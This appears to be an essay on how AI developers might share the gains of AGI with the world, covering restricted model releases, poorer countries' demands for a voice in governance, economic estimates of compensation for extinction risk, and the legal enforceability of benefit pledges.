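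In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so much better at hacking than earlier ones that the company decided not to release it to the public. Through a program called Project Glasswing, it let selected organizations use the model to fix weaknesses in their software before attackers found them. The partners it named at launch were mostly large American companies, such as Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase.

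Anthropic had some basis for its caution. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, although how much it helped with finding them was less clear.

A small bank in Peru needs protection as much as JPMorganChase does, and it has far fewer security staff. The bank probably gained something from Glasswing, because when Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, every customer can install the fix. But Microsoft wasn't going to check the bank's own payment system. If Anthropic had given the model to every bank that asked, criminals would probably have got hold of it too, and a small bank would have been an easy target. I think the restriction was probably better for the bank than an open release, though a place in the program would have been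 better still.

The wait was short, as Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use on 9 June, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. If later releases follow this pattern, poorer countries will get new models a few months late and without a few dangerous abilities. A delay of a few months could matter much more with AGI, and a company might reasonably decide that some abilities are never safe to release.

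Gabriel and Kasirzadeh describe the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London who invented obstetric forceps in the early 1600s. The family kept the design secret for more than three generations to protect their business, while mothers and babies died in births that forceps might have made safe. They had no good excuse, since sharing the design would have endangered hardly anyone. An AI company has a much better excuse for withholding a model, because releasing it may be dangerous. But withholding it can also protect the company's business, and outsiders can't easily tell which reason led to the decision.

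A company can ease the conflict by keeping a model on its own computers and letting people use it only through an interface, where it can watch for misuse. Cloud providers can check that nobody is using donated computing power to train a dangerous model. But both methods give the supplier more control, which makes coercion easier. Dennis and colleagues prefer to begin with internet connections and narrow tools, for example in farming or health care, which carry less risk. A company could also keep a dangerous model private and share its safe products, such as a new malaria drug.

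### Access or a say?

Officials from poorer countries are asking for more than access. At a UN Security Council session on AI in September, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo, objected to developing countries becoming "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere", according to Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026). She also objected to them receiving rules they had barely helped to write. Khalilur Rahman, the Bangladeshi foreign minister, who chaired the debate, asked who benefits from AI, who bears its risks and who is accountable for the harm. His questions come closer to the argument for compensation than any of the three motives that Dennis and colleagues list.

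Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said at the November summit that every country should have the chance to build, test and use AI on its own terms. She also said participants wanted an international initiative to keep the most advanced models under human control.

Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, explain why access to AI alone might not satisfy poorer countries. They argue that countries without their own AI industry have to use systems that foreign companies trained on Western data, and then face pressure to follow rules that mostly Western governments wrote. They call this a form of "technological colonialism". On their view, a cheap subscription could deepen these countries' dependence on foreign systems.

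The International Monetary Fund estimates that, under the right conditions, AI could make sub-Saharan Africa's economy about 4% larger over the next decade. For a family that lives a day's walk from a doctor, a good medical chatbot may matter more than anything their foreign minister says at the United Nations. Governments also don't always speak for the people at risk, and a minister might accept more danger in exchange for a data center outside the capital.

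Unlike chips and subscriptions, a say in decisions could let risk bearers reduce the danger or refuse it. Dennis and colleagues suggest that "sharing governance" could count as a further form of benefit sharing. They cite a UN study of seven recent international AI initiatives, which found that the G7 group of rich democracies took part in all seven, while 118 countries took part in none.

The UN has begun to offer such a say. It held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July, and the co-chairs' summary stressed the need to move beyond access towards the ability to develop, shape and govern AI, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that Guterres said in November that countries exposed to the technology should have a voice in decisions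 about it. At this year's General Assembly, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

A voice at the UN still gives poorer countries little influence, because the leading developers are mostly American and President Trump has dismissed concerns about AI's risks as a "hoax". Sam Altman and Dario Amodei both attended the Security Council session and urged governments to cooperate, but they can train their next models without permission from countries such as Congo.

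## How large would the share have to be?

Economists have a standard way to compare extra income with a chance of dying, and it gives an estimate of how much money would fairly compensate people for the danger of AGI. The estimates are rough and depend heavily on how dangerous AGI is, but for most of the levels of risk that AI researchers and executives take seriously, they are far above what the companies have set aside.

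### The price of a small risk

People often take small risks with their lives for money. Suppose a builder will work on high roofs only for an extra $1,000 a year, and the job adds one in 10,000 to his chance of dying that year. Ten thousand builders like him would earn an extra $10 million in total, and the added risk would kill one of them on average. Economists call that $10 million the value of a statistical life. It is a scaled-up price for small risks, so it doesn't mean that any of the builders would accept certain death for $10 million.

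American agencies value a life at about $10 million or more when they set safety rules. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Jones (2023) converts this into a value per year of life. If the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left is worth $10 million, each year is worth about $250,000. The average American consumes about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption.

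That ratio is uncertain. In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) uses a newer consumption figure of $56,000 and values the same 40 years of life at about 180 years of consumption, or 4.5 years of consumption for each year of life.

He also calculates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to the average American, more than the country produces per person in a year. Paying everyone on Earth at that rate would cost $830 trillion, or about seven years of world output. Nobody could pay that today, but a world economy 50 times as large, like the one Bostrom and colleagues imagined, would produce it in less than two months.

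### How big a raise would make up for the danger?

In a simple model, AGI arrives on a single day. It kills everyone with probability *d* and otherwise multiplies a person's income by *G* for the rest of their life. People consume what they earn, and the model leaves out any gains in lifespan for now.

Let *u*(*G*) be the value of living for a year on the new income, measured in years of today's income. A year of life on today's income is then worth 6. The person gains from AGI, or at least doesn't lose, if

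(1 − *d*) × *u*(*G*) ≥ 6.

The number of years the person has left drops out, because a survivor would enjoy the raise for all of them.

The answer now depends on how much good extra money does people who already have some. One common assumption is that satisfaction grows with the logarithm of income, so that every doubling adds the same amount. Then *u*(*G*) = 6 + ln *G*, and the condition becomes

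ln *G* ≥ 6*d* / (1 − *d*).

For a 1% risk, the right-hand side is about 0.061, so *G* has to be at least 1.06, a raise of about 6%. This matches the expected loss, since a 1% chance of losing something worth six years' income is an expected loss of about 6% of a year's income. For a 10% risk, the right-hand side is 0.667, so *G* has to be at least 1.95, a raise of 95%.

Satisfaction may level off faster than that. Economists describe how fast with a number called risk aversion, which is 1 for the logarithm. If it is 2, then *u*(*G*) = 7 − 1/*G*. This is 6 at today's income and never reaches 7, however rich the person becomes. The condition is now

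1/*G* ≤ 7 − 6 / (1 − *d*).

For a 10% risk, the right-hand side is 7 − 6.67, or one third, so income has to triple. If *d* is one in seven, the right-hand side is zero and only an infinite income would be enough. If *d* is higher, no income is enough, because even unlimited wealth would raise the value of a year from 6 to at most 7.

| Chance of extinction | Raise needed, logarithm | Raise needed, risk aversion of 2 |
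|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 6% |
| 5% | 37% | 46% |
| 10% | 95% | 200% |
| 14% | 166% | 4,200% |
| 25% | 640% | No raise is enough |

Which assumption is right hardly matters for a 1% risk, but it matters a great deal for the 10% to 25% that Anthropic's chief executive has given. Using 4.5 instead of six makes all the raises smaller. A 10% risk then requires a raise of 65% with logarithmic utility and 100% with risk aversion of 2. The biggest change is for a 14% risk with risk aversion of 2, where the raise falls from 4,200% to about 270%, because the level of risk above which no income is enough rises to about 18%.

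These are also break-even figures. Someone who got exactly this much would be no better off than if nobody had built AGI, and the company would keep the rest of the gains, which is the division Nozick thought unfair.

### Jones's model

Jones asks how long a society should keep using a dangerous AI. In his simpler model, each year of use makes everybody about 10% richer and carries a 1% chance of ending humanity. A year of life is worth six years of consumption at the start, and this ratio rises as people get richer. They should stop when it reaches ten, because the expected loss from the 1% risk then equals the gain from the extra growth.

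With logarithmic utility it rises very slowly, so society should run the AI for 40 years. People would then be 55 times as rich if they survived, but the chance of extinction would be 33%. With risk aversion of 2, society should stop after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk of extinction. If the danger is 2% a year instead of 1%, the stopping point is five years of consumption, which Americans have already passed, so they should never start. Jones admits that these yearly risks are "completely made up" and uses them to show how easily the answer reverses.

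His fuller model, like the calculation above, has a single risk at the start, but he assumes that without AI people would live to 100 on average and get 2% richer every year. The table shows the highest chance of extinction worth accepting.

| What AI brings if all goes well | Close to the logarithm | Risk aversion of 2 | Risk aversion of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth a year | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
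| Infinite income at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |

With risk aversion of 2, infinite income justifies a risk of only 7.1%, or one in fourteen, whereas the simple calculation gave one in seven. The difference comes entirely from the 2% growth, which would make people much richer anyway, so they gain less from AI.

Logarithmic utility implies that AI offering infinite income would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing, and it is a good reason to give more weight to the other columns. Growiec and Prettner (2025) reach a similar view in *The Economics of p(doom)*, using a different model in which a benevolent planner decides what to do about AI that could take over the world's decisions. With a realistic level of risk aversion, the planner would spend a great deal to reduce the danger, and might refuse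 to build the AI if the chance of extinction couldn't be cut to zero. The riches outweigh the danger only if satisfaction can grow without limit.

### What the companies' shares would pay each person

Anthropic's public benefit fund was worth about $70.3 billion at the offer price, enough for a single payment of $8.47 to each of 8.3 billion people. The share price has since risen to $119.68, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026). At that price, the fund is worth about $101 billion and the payment would be about $12.

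The OpenAI Foundation's $167 billion at the end of 2025 comes to about $20 per person. Its stake is probably worth more now. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, puts the company at $1.25 trillion. If the Foundation still owns 26%, its stake is worth $325 billion, or $39 per person. All these figures overstate what people would receive, since selling so many shares at once would push down their price.

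Suppose the shopkeeper in Lima lives on $8,000 a year. To make up for a 1% risk of extinction, he would need a raise of about $500 a year for life. Anthropic's $8.47 would cover the first six days of that raise, and the OpenAI Foundation's $39 would cover the first month.

We can calculate how much risk the same payments would compensate for. If he has 40 years left and each is worth six times his yearly income, his remaining life is worth $1.92 million by this method.

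| Source of the money | Payment per person, once | Extinction risk it would cover for the shopkeeper |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's fund, at the offer price | $8.47 | 1 in 230,000 |
| Anthropic's fund, at $119.68 a share | $12 | 1 in 160,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation, end of 2025 | $20 | 1 in 95,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation, at the November valuation | $39 | 1 in 49,000 |

Hardly anyone who worries about AGI thinks the danger is that small. In fairness, neither organization has offered its money as payment for risk.

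The more ambitious proposals come closer to paying enough. If Altman's American Equity Fund paid everyone in the world instead of only Americans, it would give each person about $410 a year, close to what the shopkeeper needs for a 1% risk. A windfall clause could also pay enough, but only in an extraordinary case. Giving everybody a 6% raise would take about $7.5 trillion a year, and at O'Keefe and colleagues' illustrative rates, a single company would owe that much only if it earned the equivalent of about 19% of the world's output.

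Bostrom and colleagues imagined paying every person $40,000 a year out of a vastly larger economy. That would multiply the shopkeeper's income by six, which would compensate for a 23% risk if utility is logarithmic, or a 12% risk if risk aversion is 2. For an American who lives on $40,000, it would compensate for risks of 10% and 8% respectively. So adequate compensation is conceivable if AGI makes the world many times richer and the companies or governments hand over a fixed and sizable share of the new wealth.

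People might get much of their raise through ordinary growth, without any pledge. A gain the size of the International Monetary Fund's estimate for sub-Saharan Africa, about 4% after a decade, would be enough to compensate for a risk of roughly 0.65%. But some people might not benefit from growth. If AGI put the shopkeeper out of business, a payment would have to replace his $8,000 before it compensated him for any risk.

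### Paying people or protecting them

Money spent on making AGI safer protects everyone at once, whereas a cash payment benefits only the person who receives it. If Anthropic spent its $70 billion on safety and cut the chance of extinction by more than one in 230,000, the shopkeeper would gain more from that than from his $8.47. A reduction of that size seems very easy to achieve with $70 billion, though nobody can measure such a small change in the risk.

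Jones's later paper tries to estimate how much is worth spending to reduce the danger from AI. He notes that during the Covid-19 pandemic, Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's output, mostly by staying at home, in response to a death rate of about 0.3%. Many experts think the danger from AI over the next decade is at least that large. Jones finds that spending at least 1% of output each year to reduce it is justified in most of his scenarios, and the best level averages more than 8% across his simulations. These results don't count future generations. He has to guess how well the spending would work, which is the weak point of the estimate. If the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it, the best amount can be zero.

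### Longer lives and future people

In Jones's model, longer lives are worth far more than money. With risk aversion of 2, growth of 10% a year justifies a 4.9% risk of extinction. If AI also halves the death rate, so that people live to 200 on average, the justifiable risk rises to 29%. Halving the death rate without any extra growth would justify a risk of about 26%, on the same assumptions, because a rich person gets little from another dollar but still values another year of life. Jones describes longer lives as "in the same units" as the risk of extinction.

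This is a strong argument for pledging medicine instead of cash, but it works only if AI produces treatments that double people's lifespans. Cheaper versions of today's drugs would be worth having but would justify much less risk.

The acceptable risk also depends on how much weight future people get. If AI brings infinite income but doesn't lengthen lives, giving the future more weight lowers the acceptable risk, because more is at stake and infinite income still brings only a limited gain. In one of Jones's examples, with risk aversion of 2, it falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, and it approaches zero in the limit. But if AI also halves the death rate, giving the future more weight raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, since every later generation would live longer too.

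The 91% is a poor guide to what anyone is owed today. Jones adds up the welfare of everyone who will ever live, so long lives for billions of people not yet born can outweigh the deaths of everyone alive now. Those later people can't share their gains with the shopkeeper. Jones also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. He acknowledges that many people disagree and that their view could lead to lower limits.

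### Who decides how large the risk is?

A company that had to pay according to its own estimate of the danger would have a strong reason to lower that estimate. Under logarithmic utility, admitting to a 10% risk instead of 1% would raise the payment about fifteenfold.

Experts' estimates in surveys are less self-serving but vary widely. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of the risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, and the average was above 10%. The average is the relevant figure for compensation, because someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 19% faces a 10% chance of dying overall. A payment based on a median of 5% would give people a 37% raise, when an average of 10% requires a 95% raise.

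A company could also reply that it creates only part of the risk. If five developers contributed equally to a 10% risk, each could reasonably pay a fifth of the total, which would still be about 19% of everybody's income. A company might even claim that it adds no risk because its rivals would build AGI anyway, but if all five made that claim, nobody would pay.

### Why poor people's lives come out cheaper

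The value of a statistical life depends on what people can afford. Someone with little money can't spend much on safety and may take dangerous work for low pay, so economists who infer the value of life from such choices get a low number.

Suppose a farmer in Malawi lives on $1,000 a year, a fortieth of the figure Jones uses for the average American. Under his logarithmic formula, a year of her life is worth about 2.3 years of her consumption, or $2,300, which is less than a hundredth of the American figure. To break even on the same 1% risk, she would need about $24 a year, while the American would need about $2,500.

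With risk aversion of 2, the formula gives a negative value to the life of anyone who consumes less than a seventh of the American average, or about $5,700 a year. Billions of people live on less than that, and they plainly don't think they would be better off dead. Jones fitted his curves to Americans and mentions that there are reasons for a year of life never to be worth less than a year's consumption. Applying the ratio of six to each person's own income, as in the shopkeeper's case, avoids negative values but still makes his life worth a fifth of an American's.

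Jones concludes that people in the poorest countries would be more willing to risk their lives for higher living standards. This may well be true, since $500 means more to the farmer than to almost any American. But a company that used that willingness to justify paying her $24 would be taking advantage of her poverty. American agencies avoid this problem at home by using the same average value for rich and poor citizens.

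A simple alternative is to pay everyone the same amount. At $500 a year each, this would cost about $4.2 trillion, or 3.5% of world output. For a 1% risk, the farmer would get far more than her break-even amount, the shopkeeper would get roughly his, and the American would get $2,000 too little. This mismatch seems much better than paying the farmer $24, though the American could still reasonably object.

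### When the average hides the losers

Suppose ten people each earn $10,000. AGI carries a 10% risk of killing them all, and if it goes well, one of them earns $110,000 and the others still earn $10,000. Average income doubles, which is more than the 95% raise required under logarithmic utility, but nine of the ten have faced a 10% risk of death with no increase in income.

Dividing the money equally would fix that example, but people also differ in how much they care about money. For a 10% risk, doubling everyone's income would satisfy someone whose satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income. Someone with a risk aversion of 2 would need income to triple, and would refuse any sum for a 20% risk. A company that pays enough for the average person therefore underpays more cautious people, and there may be no amount that would satisfy everyone.

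A builder who thinks $1,000 is too little for roof work can take a job on the ground. The usual estimates of the value of a statistical life come largely from people who had that choice, so they leave out the higher pay that those who turned down the work would have demanded. AGI development exposes those people to its risks too, without letting them decline.

The company would also have to promise much more if people doubted that it would pay. Suppose the risk is again 10%, but there is only a 50% chance that survivors receive what they were promised. With logarithmic utility, the company would have to promise them nearly four times their income instead of about double. With risk aversion of 2, no promise would be large enough, because a 50% chance of unlimited wealth can't make up for any risk above about 8%.

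## Who could enforce a pledge in court?

People can trust a promise more if somebody could sue the company for breaking it. AGI endangers a farmer in Kenya as much as anyone, even if she owns no shares, has never used a chatbot and isn't named in any agreement. If a company promised to share its gains with humanity but kept them for itself, could she or anyone else force it to pay?

Who could enforce a pledge depends mostly on its legal form. The table runs roughly from the weakest form to the strongest. A treaty comes last because it could cover many countries at once, although it can be very hard to enforce. The other rows follow American law, which governs most of the leading developers.

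| Form | Who can sue | Who can change it | What a court could order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public statement | Nobody, unless it misled investors or customers | The company | Damages for the people it misled |
| Charitable pledge | The charity it names, if it names one | The donor, unless the pledge has become binding | Payment to the charity |
| Contract | The parties, and sometimes people they meant to benefit | The parties, by agreement | Payment of what the company owes |
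| Corporate charter | Shareholders with a large enough holding | Directors and shareholders together | An order blocking a decision |
| Charitable trust | The state attorney general, a trustee, sometimes a donor | Usually a court | Return of assets, removal of trustees |
| Completed transfer of shares | The new owner | The new owner | Return of the shares, or damages |
| Statute | Whoever the law authorizes | The legislature | Whatever the law provides |
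| Treaty | Usually only governments | The governments that joined | Compensation, with weak means of collecting it |

### Statements and pledges

Google featured its motto "Don't Be Evil" in the prospectus for its 2004 share sale, but the words weren't legally binding, according to ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). Investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus, though courts usually dismiss slogans as too vague for anyone to rely on. Any damages would go to the investors, so a company that lied about a gift to humanity might have to compensate its shareholders but owe nothing to the people it had promised to help.

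A pledge to a particular charity can be easier to enforce. In 1921 Mary Yates Johnston promised Allegheny College in Pennsylvania $5,000, payable after her death. She paid $1,000 early and then changed her mind. The college sued her estate, and in 1927 New York's highest court ruled that the promise was binding. It helped that the college had taken on a duty in return by accepting the $1,000 for a scholarship fund in her name. Anthropic's co-founders can revoke their pledges, and a promise to give to good causes in general leaves no particular charity that could sue.

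### Could the farmer claim under a windfall clause?

A windfall clause would be a contract. O'Keefe and colleagues propose that the company sign it with the distributor, the organization that would hand out the money, so the distributor could sue if the company didn't pay. But if the distributor's managers were too friendly with the company, they might not enforce the contract.

American law sometimes lets an outsider enforce a contract. In *Lawrence v. Fox*, an 1859 New York case, Holly lent Fox $300, and Fox promised to pay it to Lawrence, to whom Holly owed the same amount. Fox didn't pay, and the court let Lawrence sue him because Lawrence was an intended beneficiary of the promise. Someone who would merely have gained from the contract is an incidental beneficiary and can't sue. If your neighbor hires a gardener who never turns up, you have no claim, even if a tidier garden next door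 would have raised the value of your house.

An intended beneficiary doesn't have to be named in the contract. If the money were due to a trust with all living people as equal beneficiaries, the farmer would have a plausible claim. If experts were free to spend it on whatever did the most good, she would have almost none, because nobody would have promised her anything in particular.

Even with the trust, she might lose. In *Martinez v. Socoma Companies* (1974), three companies had agreed with the US government to train and hire unemployed residents of East Los Angeles, and allegedly failed to. Some residents sued, but California's Supreme Court decided that they were only incidental beneficiaries, partly because the contracts served a wider public purpose and provided for refunds to the government instead of damages to residents. A company could argue much the same about a clause written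 for the common good. The farmer's case would be somewhat stronger than the residents', because a windfall clause would be a private contract, and courts are especially reluctant to let members of the public enforce government contracts.

The drafters could avoid the argument by writing that every living person is an intended beneficiary and may sue. They should also bar the company and the distributor from changing the terms on their own. Otherwise, the two could generally reduce or cancel her share until she had relied on it, sued over it or accepted it at their request. Companies would probably resist giving eight billion people the right to sue them, and commercial contracts often exclude outsiders' rights.

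The farmer would also need a lawyer. Under the illustrative rates, a company with profits of 2% of world product would owe about $30 per person, far less than the cost of a lawsuit. The total for Kenya's roughly 57 million people would be about $1.7 billion, and many lawyers would pursue that sum if a court let one case represent all Kenyans. It would be simpler for the pledge to let each country's government, or an approved charity, sue on behalf of its people.

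### What a public benefit corporation owes the public

OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware public benefit corporations, but the law gives the public no right to hold them to their purpose.

Section 365 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in its charter. The farmer is plausibly one of those affected people. But under the same section, directors owe no duty to anyone because of such an interest or an interest in the public benefit, so she can't sue them for failing to consider her.

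Only shareholders can enforce the balancing duty, and section 367 requires them to hold at least 2% of the company's shares, alone or together. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough when that is less than 2%. At $119.68 a share, about 16,700 Anthropic shares would meet the $2 million test, whereas 2% of the company would cost more than $40 billion. While OpenAI remains unlisted, its threshold is about $25 billion at its latest valuation.

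The lower threshold makes a lawsuit against Anthropic quite feasible, since two thousand people with $1,000 of shares each could bring one together, and some of them might care a great deal about people such as farmers in Kenya. Winning would be much harder, because the law treats directors as having done their duty if their decision was informed, disinterested and not so bad that no person of sound judgment would approve it. Owning shares in the company doesn't by itself make a director's decision self-interested.

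If Anthropic's board refused to add shares to its public benefit fund after the price had doubled, and spent the money on data centers, shareholders could sue. The directors would probably win by producing minutes showing that they had discussed the public's interests and taken advice. If they had never considered the public, a court might block the decision but would be unlikely to make them pay damages. Unless the charter provides otherwise, failing to balance the public's interests with those of shareholders doesn't count as disloyalty or bad faith when the directors have no conflict of interest, and Delaware companies can excuse their directors from damages for mere carelessness.

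A recent case shows how strong this protection is. *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026) describes a dispute over MPower Financing, a public benefit corporation that was short of cash in early 2025. A committee of independent directors accepted a rescue that let two existing lenders raise their stake from about 25% to nearly 85%, and other shareholders sued. Directors of an ordinary company must seek the best price for shareholders when control changes hands, but Delaware's Court of Chancery ruled in July 2026 that this duty doesn't apply to public benefit corporations. It dismissed the case because the shareholders conceded that the committee was disinterested and challenged only its search for better offers, not how it had balanced the other interests.

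The ruling makes it easier for directors to be generous, since investors can't insist on the highest price. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gives the example of Twitter. Its directors might have thought Elon Musk the wrong person to run a public forum, but his offer was so high that refusing it would have broken their duty to shareholders. A public benefit charter would have let them consider more than the price. It wouldn't have required them to refuse him, just as Anthropic's charter doesn't require the company to give anything away.

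### The attorneys general

Members of the public usually can't sue a charity just because it exists to help people like them. American states leave most enforcement to the attorney general, the state's chief legal officer. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits, which in OpenAI's case means "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Voters in Delaware, which has about a million people, elected her.

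OpenAI had at first proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Jennings began a review in October 2024, hired an investment bank to examine the terms, and worked with Rob Bonta, the attorney general of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters. In October 2025 both agreed not to object to a revised plan, in return for a series of commitments:

- The OpenAI Foundation keeps its power over who sits on the company's board.
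- On safety and security, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not the shareholders' financial interests.
- A safety committee of the Foundation can halt the release of a model, even one that passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
- The Foundation must notify California at least 21 days before it consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission or a weakening of its own rights.

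The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) is much more binding than a blog post because OpenAI signed it, either side can take disputes to a court in San Francisco, and neither can end it alone. The attorney general can hire experts to review a major change and bill the Foundation for them. OpenAI also agreed to publish a yearly report on progress towards its mission, whereas Delaware law requires only a report to shareholders every two years.

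Bonta would still need legal grounds to stop a change, though, because advance notice doesn't give him a veto. The Foundation's control comes from a special class of shares, which its board may decide to give up. The agreement also sets no minimum for what the Foundation must give away and doesn't require it to spend anything outside the United States. It describes the Foundation's charitable assets in California as benefiting "the People of California". Either attorney general could sue to recover the money if the Foundation's directors looted it. But if they spent all of it on worthy research in San Francisco, the farmer would get nothing and probably nobody would have a case.

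*Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the restructuring, counts 20 concessions. It calls the result "inherently contrary" to OpenAI's charitable mission but a substantial improvement on the first proposal. That assessment seems fair. The attorneys general won more on safety than on money, which may suit the farmer.

But the farmer can't make the attorneys general of California and Delaware act. California's attorney general can authorize a private person to bring a case over a charity, but can also refuse. Future attorneys general might care less about OpenAI, and the farmer can't vote in either state.

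### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk tried to enforce OpenAI's founding promise. He co-founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and gave it about $38 million in its early years. He sued in 2024 and later asked for any damages to go to OpenAI's charity.

A donor normally can't sue a charity for disappointing him, so Musk had to show that his gifts had created a charitable trust, meaning OpenAI had accepted the money for a specific purpose and was legally bound to it. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* reports that he said he had attached two conditions, that OpenAI would be open source and that it would remain a nonprofit. Fortune (2025) reported that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers indicated early on that she would lean towards blocking the restructuring if there was a trust. If there was none, Musk had no right to challenge the restructuring.

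In an October 2025 motion, OpenAI (2025) argued that no such trust existed and that Musk had no standing to sue. In January 2026, the judge refused to end the case on those grounds, in an order published by FindLaw. She threw out two of Musk's claims against Microsoft but let him argue that Microsoft had helped OpenAI's leaders breach their duties. She also found that he could sue even though he had donated through an intermediary.

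At the trial, which began in late April, Musk sought hundreds of billions of dollars from the defendants. He also sought Altman's removal from the board and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. OpenAI's lawyers replied that his donations weren't specific enough to create a trust, and that a stake of roughly $200 billion had made the nonprofit one of the best-funded in the world, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*.

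The jury never reached those questions. After three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, it found on 18 May that Musk had missed a three-year deadline for suing. The verdict was only advisory, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), but the judge accepted it. She dismissed the claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment because they were filed too late, according to Fortune (2026). Musk complained that he had lost on "a calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. No ruling from that court is known. According to the University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, an appeal would probably be limited to the question of when he should have realized that OpenAI had changed.

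So no court has decided whether OpenAI broke a binding promise, and the case shows how hard it is for a private person to get a ruling. Musk was one of the world's richest men, had helped found the organization, and had made gifts that he said came with conditions, but he still sued too late. The farmer has given OpenAI nothing, so she would have had no standing however early she sued. She would also be unlikely to notice within three years that a company in San Francisco had changed its corporate structure.

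Musk also runs a rival AI developer, so he stood to gain from OpenAI's defeat. That doesn't make his claims wrong, but the public can't count on a competitor's interests matching its own. He could have settled on terms that helped only him. The attorneys general won their concessions almost seven months before the verdict, without a trial, because OpenAI didn't want them to oppose its restructuring.

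### An independent trustee

A promise matters less once the company has handed over the shares. The OpenAI Foundation already owns its stake, and if OpenAI tried to take it back, the Foundation could sue like any other owner. Anthropic's fund doesn't have this protection yet, since Anthropic owns the fund. But owning shares doesn't oblige a foundation to pay the farmer.

An independent trustee could help enforce a pledge. Suppose a company irrevocably gave shares to a trustee, who had a legal duty to divide the income equally among all living people. The trustee could sue the company for any unpaid dividend. If the trustee stole the money, a court could order repayment and appoint a new trustee.

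Somebody would still have to bring that case. The beneficiaries of an ordinary family trust can sue the trustee, but courts have trouble with trusts for very large groups. In 1986 an English court struck down a trust for the inhabitants of West Yorkshire, partly because a trust for some 2.5 million people was unworkable. A trust for everyone alive would have more than 3,000 times as many beneficiaries. The size of the group would matter less for a charitable trust, but enforcement would again fall mainly to an attorney general. A judge might also doubt that equal payments to everyone, including billionaires, are charitable. The safest course would be a special law that recognized the trust and gave several named, independent bodies in different countries the right to sue the trustee.

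Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is the closest thing a leading developer has to an independent guardian. Because it elects most of the board, it could replace directors who broke the company's promises. That might work better than a lawsuit, because directors can approve a gift that no judge would order. According to *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026), the founders' company holds 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, which elects the other three directors, and any four of that company's seven members decide how to cast its vote.

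But the trustees don't represent the farmer in any way she could enforce, because Anthropic set up the trust to serve a purpose rather than named people. In 2023 Anthropic said that the company and groups of large, long-standing shareholders could enforce the trust. Zinner reports that the existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote, for one-year terms that they can renew without limit. The trust's chair, Shah, is also due to help run the public benefit fund, so he would be a poor choice to police its spending. The trust would be a more convincing enforcer if Anthropic gave it a written duty to make sure the fund pays out, and let an outside body sue if it didn't.

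### Statutes and treaties

Congress could solve most of these problems by requiring AI companies to share their gains and giving everyone, including foreigners, the right to sue for their share. The law would have to state that right explicitly, because American courts seldom let individuals enforce a federal law unless Congress clearly meant them to. A later Congress could repeal the law.

Kenya could pass a law of its own. Its constitution lets people sue in the public interest, and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan civil-society group, brought the biometric data case against Worldcoin. But Worldcoin had collected the data in Kenya. If Kenya imposed a levy on the profits of a company with no offices or bank accounts there, it would need help from American courts to collect the money, and those courts generally refuse to collect foreign taxes.

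A treaty could commit the United States to help, but that wouldn't automatically let the farmer enforce it in court. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had violated the treaty rights of 51 Mexicans on death row and had to review their cases. The US Supreme Court decided in 2008 that American courts didn't have to obey that ruling unless Congress passed a law to carry it out. Texas executed one of the men, José Medellín, a few months later.

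Treaties can do better when governments set up a fund and let people claim from it. Under a 1992 agreement on oil spills, companies that receive large amounts of oil by sea pay into an international fund. A fisherman who loses his income to a tanker spill can claim from it directly, and if it turns him down he can sue it in his own country's courts. An AI treaty could similarly charge developers and give every resident of a member country a yearly claim, with no need to prove harm. The farmer could then sue in a Kenyan court instead of one in Delaware. Kenya belongs to the oil fund, but the United States, where most of the leading AI developers are based, never joined.

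## Would the pledges be kept once the gains arrive?

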